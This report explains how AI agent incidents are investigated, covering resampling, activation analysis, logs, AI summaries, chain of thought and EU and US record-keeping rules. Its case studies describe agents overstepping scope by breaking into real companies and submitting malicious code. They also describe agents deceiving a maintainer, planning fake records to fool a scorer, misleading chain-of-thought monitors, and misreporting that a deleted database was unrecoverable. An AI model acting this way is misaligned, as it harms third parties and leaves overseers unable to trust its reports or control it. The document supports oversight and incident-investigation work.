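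Because Anthropic had the weights, it could also examine the model's activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an output. It used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions to examine 234 actions for which the written reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. This may mean that the written reasoning left out a doubt about whether the environment was simulated, but the tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

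### How the agent's own activity weakened a reminder

Anthropic suspected that the agent kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message near the points where the agent had taken harmful actions. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the agent must not interact with any others. Without the message, the agent never stopped. When the message was the last thing in the context, the agent stopped 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 55 percent when one turn of the agent's own activity followed the message, 45 percent with two turns and 40 percent with three.

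With only 20 runs for each position, the drop from 90 to 40 percent would still be convincing, but the differences between 55, 45 and 40 percent could easily be due to chance.

The sentence stating the rule had very different effects depending on where it appeared in the context, so a journal has to preserve the order of the context as well as its contents. An investigator who finds the rule in a transcript may be wrong to conclude that the agent had been warned and chose to ignore it.

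Another incident in the assessment shows how edits can separate two explanations. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, was looking for a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with nearly the same name. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It went on to download user records and delete an account. Anthropic resampled the run with extra evidence, either that the company was real or that the agent had no permission:

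| Added to the transcript | Any action against the real company | Changes to data, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect given that the agent had already written that it was real. Clearer statements of what was in scope would therefore probably have helped Opus 4.7. The results also agree with the agent's stated reasoning, so resampling can support a model's account as well as undermine it.

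### When an apparently good decision was luck

Resampling can also change how an investigator judges a decision that looked good. In the third incident, an internal Anthropic model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It eventually recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In its July account, Anthropic could only report that the agent had stopped. When Anthropic later resampled from that moment, allowing up to ten actions per run, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs.

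The model's recognition that the company was real affected whether it stopped. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real. It also stopped 14 percent of the time after a neutral insertion, so some of the effect may come from interrupting the reasoning.

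The 5.5 percent figure is more reassuring if the agent's repeated chances to stop are independent. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 68 percent chance of stopping within 200 actions, because 1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68. If the same features of the context kept it going each time, additional actions would raise the chance of stopping much less. Anthropic says it doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

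In another edit, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The original instructions had not given it this option. In every run with the edit, the model gave up within four turns of the target going down, which suggests that the added instruction could have prevented the incident.

### The UK institute's replay

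The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar question about the agent, also running on Mythos 5, that had tried to get malicious code past an open-source project's maintainer. In August, AISI said it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It published a further investigation on 23 October (AISI, 2026).

On the same day, Anthropic published a companion study of the transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. The two organisations did separate analyses but shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

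In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from a compaction summary made just before it submitted the malicious code. The summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated. The researchers first replaced this wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people.

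The researchers ran the agent 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Each run could last up to 50 turns. A separate AI model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, or tried or prepared to. In a parallel experiment, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

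With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate of continuing is probably above 86 percent.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the agent not to attack the maintainer and to undo its earlier actions. The agent continued the attack in three of 25 runs. It is alarming that an explicit prohibition sometimes failed, but it did cut the rate from 100 percent to 12 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

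Anthropic's single line about the public internet stopped the original attack, while 16 clarifications from AISI did not. Where the evidence appeared may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, before the agent had committed to its plan. AISI spread its clarifications through a long summary, after the agent had posted a deceptive message to the maintainer. The summary also still listed the malicious code change among the next steps, so an agent that followed its own notes would have found reasons both to stop and to continue.

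Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said it would. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models, including Mythos 5. An investigator who asks a single question can therefore misjudge how inconsistent a model is.

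The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the pattern as "motivated reasoning", because the bad arguments always favored continuing the task and Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real, so only a model that got the answer wrong needed bad arguments.

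The researchers got a more persuasive result by taking the 25 runs with all the clarifications and asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the runs, an AI reviewer that saw only the tool calls and their results judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favored a link in only one run.

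### From a rate to a cause

A resampling rate describes what a model tends to do in a given context. An investigation is usually about one event, and a rate can only make an explanation of that event more or less likely.

The Opus 4.7 agent acted against the real company in 69 percent of runs without a banner forbidding access and in 23 percent of runs with one. If the banner never provokes an action that would otherwise not have happened, it would have prevented about two thirds of the actions that occurred without it, since (69 − 23) / 69 ≈ 0.67. There is therefore roughly a two-in-three chance that a banner would have prevented the action in the actual incident. More runs could not make this certain, because the original run happened only once.

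The rate also depends on where the investigator starts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original runs, or 21 percent. When restarted from the summary in the worst of those runs, it attacked every time. Earlier events had already made an attack likely by the time the harness wrote the summary, and resampling from that point can't identify them. To find where a run went wrong, an investigator has to resample from several earlier points and see where the rate rises.

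Anthropic notes that a resampled model may misbehave partly because it is continuing misconduct already in the transcript. This affects Anthropic's tests at actions 58 and 67 less than AISI's replay, because the agent had not yet done anything harmful at those points. The problem is worse when investigators put another model into the transcript, because the transcript may contain actions that model would never have taken.

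A model's choice at one decision point can be a poor guide to how it behaves over a whole task. When Anthropic gave the newer model Claude Opus 5 the Mythos 5 transcript at action 67, Opus 5 declined to go ahead on the next turn in every run. Given the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. Anthropic then ran 150 full simulations per model, each starting from the beginning. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of its runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent.

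Measured rates depend on definitions too. At action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs in one experiment, but went ahead with its plan in about 77 percent of runs in another. The two experiments covered different numbers of turns and counted different outcomes. Both used AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates, because a classifier error would often affect both sides of a comparison.

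When the tools are simulated, more runs can't show whether the model would behave the same way in the real world. In Anthropic's full simulations, every run with a severely harmful action also contained reasoning that something about the situation was fake. That was true in the simulations, although it had been false in the incident. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a simulation might behave well in the real world, or it might wrongly conclude that something there is fake, as Mythos 5 did.

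Rerunning a model can also understate how badly it would behave outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the incident, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of its runs. Opus 5 did so in 1 percent and the later Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models recognised far more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often reasoned that the environment was simulated.

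Resampling also keeps the weights fixed, so it can find causes only in the context. To investigate why Mythos 5 had these tendencies, Anthropic took a version saved halfway through training and trained it again with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It then scored the models for biased reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The halfway version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the retrained version averaged 2.8.

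Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final model, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. It still hasn't found a single root cause. It could run this test only because it had kept the halfway version, and a transcript of the incident could not have replaced that version.

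## What readable logs, summaries and stated reasons show

Somebody has to discover that a run went wrong before anyone can replay or resample it. Investigators then have to agree on what happened and when, decide who was responsible, and explain it to the people it harmed, and sometimes to a court or a regulator. All of this requires a record that a person can read. An exact copy of every context doesn't help a judge, or even a programmer, until somebody finds the few lines that matter.

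Investigators can rarely read everything. In one case study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests of AI models. Many of its transcripts run to dozens of pages. If each took an hour to read, one person working full time would need more than three years to read them all.

People therefore depend on shorter or more selective records. Four kinds are common, and they might describe the kettle refund like this:

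| Record | Kettle refund | Who writes it, and when | What the writer works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event line | "Refund issued for order 4821." | Software, as the event happens, in words a programmer chose earlier | A few values the programmer selected |
| AI summary | "The agent refunded the damaged kettle in full." | Another model, usually afterwards | The transcript, or parts of it |
| Agent's own report | "I've refunded the full price of your kettle." | The agent, during or after the task | Whatever is in its context at the time |
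| Chain of thought | "The order says 4821, so the full price is $4,821." | The agent, before it acts | Its context at that step |

The event line is true but leaves out the amount. The summary and the agent's report sound right, but neither reveals the overpayment of $4,773. The chain of thought shows the mistake in this invented case, though a real chain of thought might not.

### Finding an incident among millions of transcripts

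Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows that what people find depends heavily on where they look. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The scan found three incidents, which the company announced on 30 July.

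The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task. Nobody had known to read the transcript in the roughly seven months since the incident.

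Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken a person about 80 years of full-time work.

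The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about those four, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch an unfamiliar incident. The first stage would also tend to drop an incident that left no sign of internet access, such as damage inside the company's network.

False alarms are a problem at this scale too. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, it would raise about 920 false alarms, while the four known incidents took place in seven runs. People would still have to read the flagged transcripts to tell real incidents from false alarms.

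### Event lines written by software

An event line is usually reliable about the event it names, because software writes it immediately and in the same way every time. Lines with a time and an account name are easy to sort into a timeline, and software can search millions of them with little computing power.

Readers may mistake a true log line for a full account. A programmer decides in advance which events to log and what to record about them, but incidents are often events nobody planned for. The shop's log would contain "refund exceeds item price" only if somebody had already thought of that mistake, and then they would probably have blocked such refunds.

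*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an investigator can trace a failure when the log leaves out the inputs. People marked the step that decided the failure in each of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An AI agent then searched the record of each run for that step. It named the right step 30 percent of the time with the complete record, and 17 percent of the time when the record left out each step's input and the description of the system.

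Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older collection of 184 failed runs whose logs record only what the agents produced. They judged that in at least 21 percent of those runs, a developer could not reliably tell from the log which step caused the failure. A bare list of events contains far less than these logs, so it would presumably make the faulty step even harder to identify.

The agent may also have written some of the words in an event line. METR found that during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project. It titled the change "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI is the automated testing of new code) and described it as temporary. Another agent labelled a malicious file a "standalone metadata test". The project's history would probably list the first change with the correct time, but with somebody else's account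 and a description the agent had made up.

### Summaries written by an AI

A summary can repeat a misleading description. METR's investigators delegated most of their analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of these agents wrote up the "diagnostics" change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other attackers had approved the change.

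METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR worries that its own picture of the agents' reasoning and deception may therefore be too charitable. One analysis agent also left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

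Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so METR was asking a model to report on conduct that other copies of it had taken part in. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught any.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have done the work in the six days available. Better instructions to the agents reduced the problems only somewhat.

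METR had no answer key for its transcripts, so it could not say how often its agents were wrong. Other researchers have measured something close to this. They take failed runs in which people have already marked the decisive error, give them to a model and count how often it names the same step. Recent results are poor:

| Test | Who looks for the error | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models | 43–52% |
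| Who&When, long runs | The same five models | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the whole run at once | 28% |
| Who&When, all runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, given an organised version | 46% |
| LongRCA Bench, very long runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the best of six methods | 24% |

The first two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The paper's percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so a single run changes a score by almost four percentage points and the ranking of the models means little.

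Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5. When given each whole run and the correct answer to its task, the model found the exact step in 40 percent of the short runs, which average about nine steps, and 3 percent of the long ones, which average 52. An investigator may not have the correct answer. The models in Zheng and colleagues' test did much better on long runs, so how a person asks the model makes a large difference.

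Luo and colleagues' method works backwards from the final result, using handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or phrases to identify the steps that led to it. The model then gets those steps in detail and the rest in outline. This raised the share of correct answers on long runs from 3 to 33 percent while using slightly less text. Mao and colleagues' test of organised and unorganised records gave a similar result. But the model was still wrong on two thirds of the long runs, and Luo and colleagues have not tested whether its answers help anyone repair an agent.

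The last row of the table comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps follow the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly price for the price of two nights. Later checks repeated the figure, and a correction elsewhere in the budget did not change it. A reader has to trace the wrong total back through these later steps to the one where the error first appeared.

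People find this difficult too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40 percent of the time, and in 38 percent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. A model that misses the official answer may have picked a step that some human readers would also pick.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the decisive error. Suppose the shop had a second agent that checked large refunds, and it approved the $4,821. Zhang and colleagues mark the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, which is the first agent's misreading. Chen and colleagues mark the point where failure became inevitable, which is the second agent's approval, since that agent was responsible for catching the error. Summaries of the same transcript would therefore attribute the failure to different agents,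 depending on the definition used.

An AI summary is more useful as a guide to the transcript than as a replacement for it. If the summary gives a step number for every claim, an investigator can check each claim against the original text. Without step numbers, the investigator must either trust the model or read the whole transcript.

### The agent's own report

An agent often reports on its own work because its task requires it or a user asks what happened. It writes the report from its context, which may lack important facts. Readers are tempted to treat the report's claims about the world as if someone had checked them.

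In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without permission and said it had panicked when queries came back empty.

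The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.

The three claims in the agent's account were not equally reliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The claim about recovery was false, which anyone could check by trying the rollback. The agent explained afterwards that it had panicked, but nothing in the public record can confirm this.

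It is also unclear why the agent was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin thought it had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. The public evidence is mostly his posts and screenshots, which can't settle the matter. A journal of the agent's context might show whether it had tried a rollback or read anything about one.

People tend to believe a confession because confessing usually harms the person who does it. An agent's confession may be just a likely reply to an angry question. In this case the agent used the same apologetic tone for its true and false statements, and the false one could have led Lemkin to give up on data he still had. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge such an answer.

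An agent's errors can make things look better or worse than they are, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming they always lean one way. According to The Register, Lemkin had complained before the deletion that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false reports. Those reports made things look better than they were, while the later one made things look worse. People make such mistakes too, as Railway did over the PocketOS data.

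An agent's success rate won't reveal this weakness. UK AISI points out that two agents with similar success rates may differ in how often they misreport their progress or leave out important information.

A model's answers to later questions can be just as unreliable, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. At action 81, the model estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 to 2 percent or less, although it had received no new evidence about the target.

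Anthropic concludes that when answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. Questioning the internal research model from another incident was more productive, because the model acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased. Interviews can produce leads, but an investigator needs another record to tell which answers to believe.

### Chain of thought

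A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the text can't be an excuse invented after an investigator asks a question. It can also record ideas the model never acted on, which a log of actions would miss. METR searched the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

In the same transcripts, agents openly stated bad intentions. They wanted to fool an automated scorer, and one planned in its reasoning to leave the scorer a "sanitized fake trajectory", meaning a cleaned-up record of its run. METR found no agents trying to manipulate their chains of thought, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen that reasoning. METR doesn't know why, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may not have learned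 to be careful about what they write in them.

Statements like these are fairly strong evidence, because writing them would not help a model look innocent. Reasoning that excuses an action deserves more suspicion. Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incident relied on the agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and the company withdrew that account after resampling.

The agent's reasoning misled software as well as people. Anthropic later tested monitors that read chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic finds this incident the most worrying of those it studied in depth. A monitor that saw only the actions and their results might have done better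 here, because it would not have read that reasoning.

In so long a run, selective quotation can also mislead. At action 81, the agent wrote that the bot protection on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The agent would look fully aware of what it was doing if an investigator quoted only the first remark, and honestly mistaken if they quoted only the conclusion.

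A chain of thought can fail as an explanation by leaving out something that influenced the action or by including a reason that made no difference. To look for an omission, a researcher changes one thing in the context, then checks whether the action changes and whether that thing appears in the reasoning. For example, if adding column headings to the order record stopped most of the $4,821 refunds, but the missing headings never appeared in the model's reasoning when it made the mistake, the reasoning would have left out a cause. To look for a reason that made no difference, the researcher changes the stated reason and checks whether the action stays the same, which is roughly what happened when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 more evidence that its target was real.

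Anthropic says that models don't always put all their thinking into words, and cites outside research and evaluations of Mythos 5. Its own experiments cover a few incidents, so they don't show how often models in general leave out what influenced them.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in small open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the faulty step of a run from the model's activations as it read the transcript. With one Qwen model, the probe found the exact step in 48 percent of short runs, while the model's own answers did so in at most 14 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it. But the probe learned from labelled examples, so its accuracy may partly reflect where faults tend to occur in this collection. The result is another sign that a model's written answers can omit information present in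 its activations, although here the model was assessing a run other than its own, not giving reasons for its own actions.

Anthropic still says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or tools that read activations, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reasonable place to start, but familiarity with chains of thought did not prevent a mistake in July. Combining them with the other methods led to the correction.

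Some providers return only a summary of the model's chain of thought, so the deployer may not have the original. The shop's log would then contain an AI-written summary where an investigator expects the model's own words. If the original read "the first number in the row must be the price", the summary might read "checked the order and confirmed the price", which leaves out the misreading. The shop could not recover the original wording from its journal, and would need the provider to have kept it.

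OpenAI gave METR the original reasoning but limited how much METR could quote, so readers mostly don't have it. METR puts paraphrases in curly brackets and adds angle brackets where it isn't sure what the original meant. It left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have implied more certainty than METR had. A log could similarly mark whether each piece of reasoning is the original or a summary, and which model wrote the summary.

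### Whether the summary can wait

A developer might object that these readable records don't need to exist in advance. If the journal is exact, a person or a model can write a summary from it on request, and write a better one if the first is wrong. Experience in 2026 largely supports this. Anthropic could repeat its search because the old transcripts still existed, and METR could send a second agent to examine a case that the first had described badly. Better models will also be able to reread old journals.

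The argument depends on the journal being complete and having survived. Parts of the Hugging Face record were missing or false, and a summary written from it would have the same gaps and errors. The argument also covers only what passed through the recording software. If a manager approves a refund by telephone, no model can find the approval in the shop's journal. Nor can it find the manager's reasons, or an understanding among the staff that regular customers get refunds without questions.

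Nian and colleagues report that agent records often lack approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. In their example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent changed the text and that a person approved the second attempt. A summary written from this log would describe an ordinary email, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or worked around a rule.

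In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues could partly work out who was responsible even without conventional logs, but they accept that no later analysis can recreate evidence that nobody captured. A log with no approval in it is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For a refund, the software could write "approval not requested" when it skips that step, so that a blank would always mean a missing record.

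When a reason is recorded also affects its value as evidence. If the manager who approved the $4,821 refund types "customer is a regular, item broken" while approving it, the note shows what the manager knew and had overlooked. An explanation given a month later, after the shop has found the loss, may be sincere but still influenced by hindsight.

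## What developers must keep, and for how long

An investigator can play back a run, resample it or read its transcript only while the records exist. Companies delete most such records on a schedule set before anyone knew there would be an incident. Some laws require companies to keep them for a minimum period, while contracts and privacy law often give companies reason to delete them sooner.

### Logs, reports and the law

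The main rules are the EU's AI Act, a voluntary EU code of practice for the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They call for different kinds of record:

| Rule | Who must comply | Kind of record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Log of events, which may be a readable log | Six months |
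| EU code of practice, incident rules | Developers that have signed it | Reports, including an analysis of causes | Five years for the information gathered |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier (very large) models | Short report | None for logs |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Short report | None for logs |

None of these rules expressly requires a journal. Under the AI Act's logging rule, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major changes, and to monitoring the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list what an entry must contain.

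Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications, a high-risk use. The log line "Application 312 rejected, 14:05" is an automatic record of an event. A regulator could argue that nobody can spot a risky rejection without seeing the application and the model's output, and the article does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The argument is good, but the article's wording doesn't settle the question, so a readable log might be enough to comply.

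The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking people out from camera images. For these systems, the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is closer to a journal because it includes exact input. However, the log need only include input that led to a match, so it may not help an investigator find out why the system missed somebody. The list also omits the software version, which anyone rerunning the search would need.

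Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to keep these logs for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them.

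The three articles do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will apply to a system already on sale by then only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles may never require the shop to log what the agent does.

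Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the first postponement mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Their 2023 standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, includes a control on event logs but lets organisations decide much of what to record. Without a more detailed standard, a company that keeps whole contexts and one that keeps a line per event could both claim good logging practice.

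### Rules that apply after an incident

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. After a serious incident, a company that has signed the code must report the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what evidence is available. The deadline for the first report ranges from two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, and is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

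The final report must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used". Few companies could write this for a long agent run without something like a journal. But the code lets them report to the best of their knowledge, and the five-year period covers the information they gathered while following the incident rules. If software deleted the transcript before anyone knew of the incident, they might have nothing to gather.

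The code can be read more strictly, because it also calls for signatories to keep track of relevant information throughout a model's life. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten before a company knows about the incident. On this reading, a company has to record such information before any incident, but the code doesn't specify how much of each run to record.

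Ezell and colleagues complained that an earlier draft required a root cause analysis without describing how to do one or what information to use. The final version improves on this by naming inputs, outputs and failed safeguards, but it doesn't specify a method. Signatories must also keep descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safety measures for ten years after its release. Those descriptions could help an investigator understand the model, but they aren't enough to run it.

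The state laws require much less. Under SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The law's five-year retention rule applies to the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, so it does not cover logs.

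Few of the incidents of 2026 would count as critical under that law. Its definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which are those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit deception and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. That provision might be relevant to the agents that tampered with their records at OpenAI, but not to the kettle refund.

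New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The report contains the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. An earlier text from the New York State Senate, which lawmakers have since replaced, would have required large developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as a model was in use plus five years. That requirement also concerned policy documents.

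These reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. A company could therefore delete a transcript in February, discover the harm in August and still report it on time, but the report would contain very little.

Once a provider has reported a serious incident with a high-risk system, EU law bars it from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. This rule may preserve the system, but it doesn't mention logs. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the rules on which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it probably has little effect yet.

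The Digital Omnibus goes further for some systems by letting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for them, order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to assess compliance. That could include journals and perhaps weights, but not data that is already gone. The power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and very large online platforms and search engines. It would not cover a small company that pays to use another company's model.

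### What model providers keep

In 2025, model providers typically kept their copies of customers' inputs and outputs for a month or two, so a company that rents a model may be unable to use those copies to fill gaps in its own journal after that. OpenAI's documentation for its API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model, gave 30 days as the usual limit for inputs and outputs kept to monitor abuse. Anthropic's privacy pages also gave 30 days for business customers, with up to two years for material flagged as breaking its usage rules. Google's policy for the Gemini API gave 55 days.

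Providers revise these terms, and large customers negotiate their own, so the shop's contract on the day of the incident sets the limit.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after responding, except in cases such as a legal duty to keep them. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, but it makes the customer's own journal the only copy. If the provider returns only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the original reasoning is lost as soon as the request ends.

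Zero retention would also prevent the use of the method Chocron and colleagues propose for tracing an unknown agent, because the provider would have no logs to search.

### How long incidents take to surface

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long records have to last. Most were runs by AI developers or testers, to which the customer limits did not apply. The dates show what a 30-day limit would have removed if it had applied and nobody had suspended it:

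| Run | When it happened | Records gone by | When people still needed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | 2 March at the latest | August, when Anthropic found the incident |
| Start of the period that METR examined at OpenAI | 26 June | 26 July | 29 July, METR's first visit |
| The main OpenAI runs that METR studied | 7–13 July | 6–12 August | 16 August, the end of METR's last visit |
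| Claude sends a false tip to the police | July | 30 August at the latest | October, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| Agent in UK AISI's test submits malicious code | From 25 July | From 24 August | Until the replay study, published 23 October |

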